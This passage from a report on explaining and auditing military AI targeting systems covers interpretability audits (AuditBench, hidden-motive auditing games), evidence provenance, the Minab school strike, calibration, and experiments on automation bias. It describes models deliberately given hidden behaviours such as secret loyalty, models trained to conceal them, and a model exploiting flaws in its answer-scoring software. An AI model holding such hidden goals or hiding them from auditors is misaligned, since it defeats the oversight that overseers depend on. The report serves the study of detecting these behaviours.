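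The computation required also limits the method. It produces about 500 tokens of description for each activation (a token is a word or part of one), so translating every position in a 10,000-token planning document would produce about five million tokens. Probes and sparse features require much less computation. It might be sensible to use them on everything and translate only the cases they flag.

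### Audits for planted objectives

Nobody knows which unstated goals a model in use has, so researchers plant a goal in a model and ask an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from mild behaviours, such as flattery, to more serious ones, such as secret loyalty to a particular country. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to disclose it.

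The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tool given to the auditor in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw text passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
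| Many answers that the model has to continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, though a helper model has to write their many prompts. Tools that read activations helped with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations, and sparse features gave little benefit on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditing agent, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it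 into a correct guess.

The results also varied by behaviour in ways an average doesn't show. With conversation alone, the auditor found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but its excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the deference in 41 audits and the concern for animal welfare in 37. Auditors who relied on different tools would therefore miss different behaviours.

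Some failures may come from the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. The paper's method worked on all seven, which is encouraging, but behaviour that appears so readily is also easier to find.

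Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder problem. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive for many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Documents about an invented research paper had taught it that the software scoring its answers favoured these habits. An auditing agent succeeded only if it found the motive behind the habits. Noqta, a technology website, reports that agents with the translation tool succeeded in 12 to 15% of audits, and those without it in under 3%. Sparse features revealed individual habits, including the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

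The auditors also had an advantage they would lack with an unfamiliar model, because the researchers applied the tool to a layer where earlier work had already located signs of the motive. Tools trained on a later layer did not reveal it. When the agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the invented paper, ordinary searching worked so well that the translation tool added nothing. An army may gain more from negotiating access to a supplier's training data than from interpretability tools.

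AuditBench's success rates do not measure how often an auditor would accuse a model that has no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models had one and the agent always had to make ten guesses. False accusations matter to a commander because serious faults may be rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations rest on an unstated goal, and an auditor catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The auditor would raise about 50 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

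### Measuring intentions

Maoz, who devised the munitions factory example, wants researchers to use ideas from the neuroscience of human intention to measure the intentions of AI systems. Neuroscientists look for brain activity that precedes an action and test whether it predicts what the person will do. But in a 2019 experiment, Maoz and colleagues found that a well-known signal of this kind preceded arbitrary choices and was absent before choices that people had reason to care about. A measure of intention validated on toy problems might likewise fail when a model has to choose a target.

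Researchers who study language models have some advantages over neuroscientists because they can record every activation, rerun the same case and change one number at a time. They have also borrowed from theories of the brain. One theory is that a "global workspace" makes selected information available to many mental processes at once. Anthropic reports that something similar in Claude holds content that doesn't appear in the output.

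The benchmark-first reply to Maoz objects that the word "intention" may mislabel a statistical system. This is a fair warning about language, because an officer who hears that a planning system "wanted" to hit a hospital may imagine malice and look for a motive when the fault is a missing term in a formula.

But a causal account of goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to assume a mind. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The earlier query applied this idea by removing the hospital from the planner's model. Option B moved to first place, so the damage to the hospital was a means to the planner's goal. If option A had stayed first, the damage would have been a side effect. This distinction matters to a lawyer, and testers can draw it without deciding whether software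 has intentions. Changing "reward" to "penalty" inside Opus 4.6 was the same kind of test in a far simpler setting.

### Auditor models

Maoz also proposes transparent "auditor" models that would watch more capable ones. Companies already use something similar for general-purpose agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes and passes cases to an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and finally people.

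Making the auditor both transparent and capable enough is difficult. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate activations with a model that is as large and opaque as its target, and it may draw inferences that the activation doesn't support. Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activity instead, but calls this only a proxy. The smaller model might never connect the hospital with the fire crews.

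A narrower auditor could be more useful. It would only run the queries described earlier, such as setting all civilian harm to zero, and report any change in the ranking, so it wouldn't need to interpret the whole plan. Ordinary code can do that, and an officer can understand the result. However, it would cover only the faults that somebody had foreseen. A general auditor might find others, but the person in charge could end up judging the auditor instead of the target, as Davidovic argues about supervising agents.

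### How ready the tools are

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had aimed to explain neural networks completely, but this has proved difficult, and it now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors in production that build on it. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This assessment carries weight because the team develops the tools and has reason to want them to succeed.

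Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for testing methods on practical tasks and notes that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on test recognition. He also says that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). A tester can therefore use these tools to reject a system or to decide what to examine next, but not yet to certify that a system has no unstated goals. Britain's AI Security Institute says more generally in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

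All of these results come from general-purpose models. The hint tests used multiple-choice questions, and the audits looked for behaviours such as flattering users and putting chocolate in recipes. None of the experiments had a model nominate targets or compare strikes, or tested whether an officer could use the output. Their success rates therefore can't be used to estimate how well the tools would work on a targeting system, whose inputs may include classified reports and sensor data unlike the text researchers used to develop them.

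Reading activations in a military product also requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not give to a customer. In a product such as Maven, reading activations would explain only the language model, not any older algorithm that had ranked the targets.

Direct evidence would require planting a military objective in a model. Testers could train some planning models to favour strikes that delay rescuers, leave others unchanged, and give officers and engineers a fixed time to tell them apart. They would need to report false alarms as well as successes, and compare the interpretability tools with simpler checks, such as rerunning the plan with the hospital removed. These tests are becoming more urgent as armed forces seek to use language models for more tasks. Davidovic notes that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced a $100 million prize for software that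 lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

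## Tracing the evidence behind a recommendation

A recommendation's *provenance* is the record of which sources it rests on, how old they are, and how people and software processed them. An explanation of the model covers how it gets from input to output, not where the input came from. Even a tester who could read every activation inside a planning model would not know whether the photograph it received was taken this morning or ten years ago. Either the model's processing or its input can be sound when the other is not. A detector may respond to the right features in a photograph of a launcher that drove away last week, or it may receive a recent photograph and respond to the concrete instead of the launcher.

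### What a provenance record contains

Suppose the file on the truck beside the warehouse contains four pieces of evidence. The details are invented.

| Evidence | Supplied by | Age | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck is a launcher, 92% confidence | Drone camera | 20 minutes | Detector, version 14; an analyst confirmed the label |
| Warehouse stores missiles | Target database | 7 years | An analyst typed the entry; nobody has checked it since |
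| Radio signal matches a launch unit | Classified intercept | 1 day | Signal-matching software |
| Launcher reported near warehouse | Allied liaison officer | 15 minutes | A language model summarised the drone detection |

Source links let an analyst open the original photograph instead of relying on the label. A processing log lists each person and program that handled the evidence, including the software version. Here it would show that the fourth item is a copy of the first. Other software can flag conflicts between sources, for example if a civilian map shows a school at the same coordinates. Flags for missing data are harder to build because someone has to specify what data should be there, such as an image of every building taken in the past 90 days.

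The database needs to record more than one date for each piece of evidence. The sensor observed the warehouse on one day, an analyst interpreted the image on another, and someone may have checked the conclusion later. If the database keeps only the date of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake in the record of a seven-year-old judgement will make the judgement look new.

How quickly evidence goes stale depends on what it describes. A truck's position may be wrong within the hour, while a warehouse may keep the same use for decades. If 2% of buildings change use each year, a label that was correct when assigned has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of still being correct ten years later. The 2% is an assumption, but an army could estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample of its labels.

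All of this is ordinary database work that needs no access to a model's internals, so it is possible even with an opaque model from a secretive supplier. But it works only for databases that someone has connected.

### What a confidence of 92% means

Officers also want to know how likely the system is to be right. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the detector is calibrated, about 92 of every 100 trucks it labels as launchers with 92% confidence will be launchers. If only 70 are, an officer who trusts the stated confidence will expect about 8 errors when there are actually 30.

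Testers check this by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups:

error = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |share correct in group *b* − average confidence in group *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose the detector also makes 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 62 right. The error is then 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.12. Nearly all of this error is among the high-confidence predictions, which officers are most likely to act on, but the average doesn't show that. Small tests can also mislead, because with only 100 trucks, even a perfectly calibrated detector could easily get anywhere from 87 to 97 right.

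A detector that was well calibrated in a test may be poorly calibrated in another place. Suppose half the trucks in the test were launchers, but only one in 20 is a launcher in the district where the army uses the detector. When launchers and other trucks are equally common, a confidence of 92% means odds of 11.5 to 1 that a truck is a launcher. In the district, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the same image gives odds of 11.5 to 19, or a probability of about 38%, though the detector still reports 92%. This calculation assumes that launchers and other trucks look the same in the district as they did in the test.

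Calibrating a system requires someone to find out afterwards what the target was. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, was interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He thinks that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. An army that records only whether its missiles destroyed their targets can calibrate its predictions of destruction but not its judgements about who was inside them.

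### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The school had announced at most about half an hour earlier that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in conflicts, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, the local prosecutor announced a toll of 156, down from an earlier 168.

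The neighbouring compound was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and had once included the school building. According to Just Security, the US Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as a military target. Evidence that this classification was wrong had been accumulating for years. The table draws on 袁's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's reporting, and 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of later American reports.

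| Date | Available evidence |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the base and school in one compound |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Images show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst records the changes |
| December 2025 | Images show many people apparently playing in the schoolyard |

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst's note did not reach the commanders because the analyst entered it in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

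Accounts differ on how old the evidence was. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources said the school was among targets with decade-old information. Both could be true, because the classification may have been older than the image attached to it. An image from 2019 should already have shown the fence and the painted walls. In that case, a newer image alone would not have saved the school, because someone also had to look at it and reconsider the label.

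According to 袁, both the old database and its replacement carried warnings that information about Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing staff for targets, and analysts first updated those that seemed most threatening, such as missile launchers and aircraft. When the war began, they had not reached many of the lower-priority targets, including the school. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) adds that gaps in the targeting database seem to have contributed directly to the mistake. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, which two of CNN's sources attributed to "expediency".

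### What Maven and Claude did

Less is known about the software. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* reports that planners can use Maven to generate target lists from the database, including with Claude, and adjust them to favour measures such as distance or the probability of destruction. Neither measure would lower the rank of an old entry, and a building that has stood in the same place for years is, if anything, easy to hit.

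Like Defense One, The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and added that it helps identify points of interest. These accounts describe the system in general. Public reporting has not established whether either program ranked this building or what the approving officer saw on the screen.

In March, former officials blamed the strike on human error instead of AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026). By September, news organisations were reporting that an unreleased Pentagon review had found over-reliance on AI among the causes. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) also lists cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Human error and over-reliance on AI are compatible explanations, since people could have left the record out of date and then relied on software to detect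 the problem.

Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网). A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. Whether or not that is a fair account of Palantir's obligations, some users were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

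### The official inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Analysts would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third stage, but CNN's sources said in July that nobody had ordered that stage. Findings from a separate investigation went to Central Command in April. One US official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay came from having to examine failures going back years.

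Other sources objected that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, even though the interviews might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. This is a serious drawback of secrecy. Testers also need known errors like this one to measure how often old database entries are wrong.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Later that month, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked in a letter why the school had stayed on the target list for years after an analyst's warning. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so this account of the causes relies mainly on what unnamed officials told reporters.

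### Which explanation could have helped

A faithful explanation of the ranking software might have shown that the building scored highly because the database listed it as part of a naval base, but this would not have protected the children. A counterfactual query would have done little better. An officer could have tested what would happen if the building were civilian and learned that it would drop off the list, but the same is true of every military target.

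A date check had a much better chance. If the screen had displayed "classification last verified more than ten years ago", an officer would have had a reason to request a recent image, and an image from December 2025 showed the schoolyard in use. The legal duty to take precautions also requires such checks where possible. A conflict flag might also have worked. Software could have matched the 2019 note to the target by its coordinates, but only if somebody had connected the two systems.

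The databases already carried warnings about old data, and commanders went ahead anyway. If the same warning appeared on most Iranian targets, it would not have helped anyone decide which to recheck first, and people quickly learn to dismiss a message they see often. A better warning would mark only the entries where an error would do the most harm, such as old classifications of buildings near homes or schools.

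An army could also make the check compulsory by having software keep any building with an expired classification off the strike list until a named person had compared the entry with a recent image. At ten minutes each, 20 people could check 1,000 buildings in a little over eight hours. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could have allowed time for this. Commanders would probably still want a way to override the rule, but they would be less comfortable giving "expediency" as a reason if the software logged who used the override and why.

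Suppliers won't build this kind of software unless a contract calls for it. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

### An experiment with evidence and explanations

Showing people the evidence helps only if they look at it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 online participants who had no special expertise. Each participant judged eight factual claims with the help of an AI system, which labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two documents the system had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the system's answer or do more research.

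One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. The third group's explanation only repeated the verdict and the percentage.

Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The second figure is low partly because it includes the group with no real explanation. Among people who saw explanations of uncertainty, the figures were 65% and 59%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants accepted 73% of the system's correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they accepted its answers.

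Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a summary they could read instead of opening every document. This is reasonable when the summary is accurate, but a person who reads only the summary can't tell whether it is.

The certainty scores influenced participants even though they gave no indication of whether the system was right, which should worry anyone designing a targeting display. Warren and colleagues chose the claims so that high certainty was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one, yet participants followed the system 63% of the time when it was very certain and 47% of the time when it was not.

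The study can't show how much the evidence improved decisions, because every group had access to it. Participants also had an easier task than an officer would, because the researchers told them that the documents were reasonably reliable. In Minab, the target record was wrong. An officer who opened it would have seen the site listed as a naval base, which matched the recommendation, and might have approved the strike with more confidence. The Israeli experiments in the next section, which displayed source data, are closer to the military task.

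Some of the findings probably still apply to officers. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on at least one source link only 22–28% of the time. In this experiment, where the documents opened in the same window, all but three of the 208 participants looked at one or more. Officers are trained and have far more at stake, but they are also busy, so where the evidence appears may matter at least as much to them.

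### When the record itself misleads

Several sources in a file can repeat the same error. In the truck's file, the drone detection gave a 38% chance that the truck was a launcher, after the officer allowed for how rare launchers were. A second, independent detection of the same strength would raise that to 87%. The liaison officer's report looks like a second detection but is a copy of the first, so the chance is still 38%. If both reports came from the same army's systems, the officer could find the copy in a processing log, but an ally may remove a report's history before sharing it.

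Coverage of Minab has the same weakness. Several outlets described the Pentagon review in September, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) traces the findings to a single Bloomberg investigation. A reader who counted each article as separate confirmation would be too confident in the findings.

Language models could make copying both more common and harder to detect. Suppose a model uses the old entry on the warehouse in a fluent summary of the district, which carries today's date. An analyst quotes the summary in a briefing, a second model draws on the briefing, and the seven-year-old judgement now appears in three recent documents. Software could prevent this by attaching to every generated sentence the date of the oldest source it depends on. Tracking dates by sentence is demanding, but a single date for the whole document would make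 nearly every summary look out of date because of some harmless old detail.

Classified sources limit what the record can show. An officer who isn't allowed to know who supplied an intercept could still see its date, a reliability rating and whether it shares an origin with another item in the file. Even these details can sometimes give a source away, so intelligence agencies will want to withhold some of them. People may then look for other signs of reliability. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of their sources, some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style or took statistics as a good sign. An officer might similarly trust an intercept because it contains precise coordinates, even though these don't guarantee that the target is military.

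Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time operators have to review intelligence on a target "exceedingly small". A real file is also much longer than the two documents in the experiment, and some of its links may lead to systems that the officer can't open. Designers should therefore put the date of the last check beside the approval button, where the officer can read it in a second. An officer under orders to produce more targets could still read the date and press the button.

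## What explanations do to the decisions of military users

An officer who approves a strike after seeing that the target's classification is ten years old may be making the wrong decision despite having the right information. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, showing only some people an explanation, and recording what everyone does. The results conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

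### Counting right and wrong advice separately

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's incorrect advice because one relies on the machine too much. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's correct advice because one distrusts the machine. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An explanation can reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so a useful study reports both how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice.

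In an illustrative example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Without explanations, officers accept 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 60%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Right advice rejected | 180 | 90 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40 | 60 |
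| Wrong advice rejected | 60 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 850 |

With explanations, correct decisions rise from 78% to 85%, but wrong approvals also rise from 40 to 60, and on a target list those are strikes on the wrong people. The officers also become worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between their acceptance rates for the two shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30. A study that measured only accuracy would miss both problems. By that measure, an officer who approved everything would do better than either group, with 900 correct decisions, but would also approve all 100 bad strikes.

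The explanations prevent 90 wrong rejections but cause 20 wrong approvals, so they do more harm than good if a wrong approval is more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrong rejection. The commander in an earlier example, who considered killing the wrong person nine times as bad as letting a militant go, should switch them off. A logistics officer choosing between supply routes might sensibly keep them.

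The total number of approvals is even less informative. It rises from 760 to 870 in this example, but 870 approvals could include all 100 wrong recommendations or none of them.

Researchers also have to decide which recommendations count as correct. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points out that the law of war permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A study that counted every recommendation to attack a lawful target as correct would record this restraint as algorithm aversion.

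### Whether military users trust AI too much

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and asked participants whether they would approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This contradicts much of the legal and ethical writing on targeting, which assumes that officers will defer to the machine. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

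The study's abstract calls the added details "explainable AI" features. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reprints the abstract, describes them as three points of source data. A blog comment is weak evidence, but this one fits Shereshevsky's description. If it is right, the experiment tested the effect of showing users where the information came from, and it reveals little about heat maps or other methods that explain how a model works.

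The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary both describe how willing participants were to approve strikes, but neither gives separate approval rates for good and bad targets. Participants who saw more detail may have become better at recognising sound recommendations, or more willing to approve any recommendation. The abstract says that the features promoted more thoughtful evaluation, which favours the first reading, although careful evaluation can still lead to wrong decisions.

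The finding of no automation bias is also narrow, because it only compares software with human analysts. Suppose officers approved 95% of bad targets from human analysts and 90% from software. They would show algorithm aversion on this measure, even though they trusted both sources far too much. Participants also had no quota of targets to meet, unlike the Israeli officers who reportedly approved Lavender's suggestions within seconds.

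Kahn and colleagues did count the acceptance of wrong advice separately. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

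In the easier rounds, people could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it in about 8% of cases, compared with 18% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. This is good evidence that the cadets were less prone to automation bias on this task, but weaker evidence for Kahn and colleagues' suggestion that military education was the reason. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and a person's AI background did not predict who made these errors.

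The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers after any advice. Its summary tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but its discussion of the results gives 6.5% and 11.6% and doesn't explain the difference. In both versions, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44% of cases for cadets and 45% for the public, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because their method was supposed to count only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, and the totals are too large for that. The study had 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice appeared in 45% of rounds. That gives about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 cases used in the paper. If the total includes all of these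 rounds, someone who gave the right answer, received advice that agreed with it and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so such cases could make up most of the 44%.

The West Point study varied a claim about the adviser and did not test explanations. The adviser was said either to have "undergone extensive testing and training" or to be still in testing. Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations with the stronger claim and 4.6% with the weaker one, while the public hardly responded to the difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on an adviser described as well tested is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment that adviser was no more accurate than the other. A supplier's exaggerated claim could influence a real officer in the same way.

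In Australia, cadets hardly used the software's advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 cadets act as gunners protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those a computer-vision system produces, and these labels could be wrong. Other clips had no labels. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

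Reassuringly, wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but accurate labels did not help them either. In one set of clips, the trainees did much worse when the stranger had a camera than when he had a rifle, so there was plenty of room for accurate labels to help. The researchers had warned everyone that labels could be wrong, which may have led some trainees to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

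In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. An officer reviewing a score based on phone records has nothing comparable to look at.

Distrust of a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the 1988 incident in which the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output.

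### Explanations for analysts and logisticians

Few experiments have given explanations to intelligence or logistics professionals. In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) recruited 75 imagery analysts, of whom 47 finished. They were asked to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. Some saw only the AI's count. Others saw the counts from six models, with a table of statistics on how well each model fitted its data, and had to work out which model was best.

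Analysts who saw the table made 3.94 errors on average, compared with 6.06 for those who saw only a count. They did not follow the AI's advice more closely, and copying it would not have made them accurate, because the supposed AI counts were random numbers centred on the right answer. The table must therefore have helped in some other way. In the sample that Hood shows, the six models' estimates range from 4 to 26, and such wide disagreement might prompt analysts to look at the picture again. But Hood found no significant increase in engagement with the task, so this explanation remains a guess.

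The table was also an odd explanation because it gave the analysts statistics about the models without showing which cars the AI had counted. A box around each counted car would have let them find a missed sedan or a hatchback counted by mistake.

Pokorny compared SHAP scores for each feature, counterfactuals and confidence intervals as ways to explain software that predicts logistics risks. The 135 participants were military logistics professionals from France, India, Japan and the United States. They worked in permissive, degraded or contested conditions, which roughly means little, some or heavy interference. Trust was best calibrated with SHAP in contested conditions and with counterfactuals in permissive ones. Each of the nine combinations of explanation and condition would have had only about 15 people, so the finding needs to be repeated with a larger group.

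Conditions had the largest effect on the calibration of people's trust, while their satisfaction depended most on the kind of explanation. An army that asked its staff which display they liked best could therefore choose one that did little to improve their judgement. Pokorny also followed 45 people for 12 weeks and found that trust grew fastest with counterfactual explanations. That is good only if people had trusted the software too little, and the study's abstract doesn't report how often they accepted right and wrong advice.

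In *From Transparency to Agency*, Hogue studied 150 people who used software to find camouflaged objects. Hogue does not say in the abstract whether they were military personnel. Interactive explanations made the system feel more engaging but did not significantly improve people's understanding of it, and trust rose only modestly. Participants understood what the system could do but were only moderately willing to rely on it. Hogue treats this gap between understanding and trust as a problem to solve, but it may also be sensible, since someone who knows that a detector misses things has good reason to be cautious.

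### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, studied these questions on a much larger scale. It aimed to produce AI systems that users could understand, trust to the right degree and manage effectively. It concentrated on analysts who had to decide which of a system's findings to pursue, and operators who had to decide when to rely on an autonomous machine. Eleven teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped evaluate the results.

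The teams followed three strategies. *Deep explanation* altered neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or generated an explanation along with each answer. The *interpretable models* strategy replaced opaque networks with models whose structure people could follow. *Model induction* left the original model unchanged and explained it with a simpler one, as LIME does.

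DARPA planned to evaluate whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed better at their task, trusted the system when they should, and could correct its mistakes.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, according to a 2021 retrospective by David Gunning and others who ran the programme. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800 or so worked through the experiments alone, many on crowdsourcing websites. Most of the participants were not soldiers or intelligence analysts.

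Gunning and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also cancel out its benefit, as seems to have happened at some decisions in the Oregon State strategy game. An explanation's effect could change as people gained experience, so a short experiment might not predict how officers would use a system after six months.

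The retrospective also reports that people trusted a system more if they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. It presents this as progress, but higher trust leads to better decisions only if the system usually takes good advice and resists bad advice.

According to the retrospective, only a couple of the teams found that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This was the most important lesson for targeting because, if it held for officers, explanations would reduce the errors that matter most. However, some later research has found the opposite.

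### Explanations written by language models

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether a well-written explanation improves decisions. The lead author works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the 320 participants were members of the public. They predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student passed a course, from a table of facts about that person. The language model GPT-4o also made predictions, which were right roughly 67 to 76% of the time. One group saw only the model's predictions, while the others also saw neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanations.

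None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase in how often people followed the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. The results therefore don't show that persuasive writing is especially dangerous.

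The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. Much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a fairly accurate adviser more often did not make people more accurate. This outcome is worse than the one in the example of 1,000 recommendations, where acceptance of right advice rose enough to improve accuracy. Because the researchers had not planned this analysis before the experiment, others need to replicate the result before anyone treats it as an established effect.

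GPT-4o is an old model. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models, found the text broadly similar, and expect similar results. They may be right about the writing, but a more capable model would make fewer mistakes, and people might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

Other civilian research gives little reason to expect large benefits. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others, which found that adding explanations based on features or rules often makes people no more accurate than showing them a prediction alone. They also cite 2025 work by Steyvers and others, in which people overestimated how accurate language models were when the models explained their answers. Explanations have helped in some studies, including a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and others at an art festival, where they improved people's decisions about which mushrooms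 to pick.

### Why the results differ

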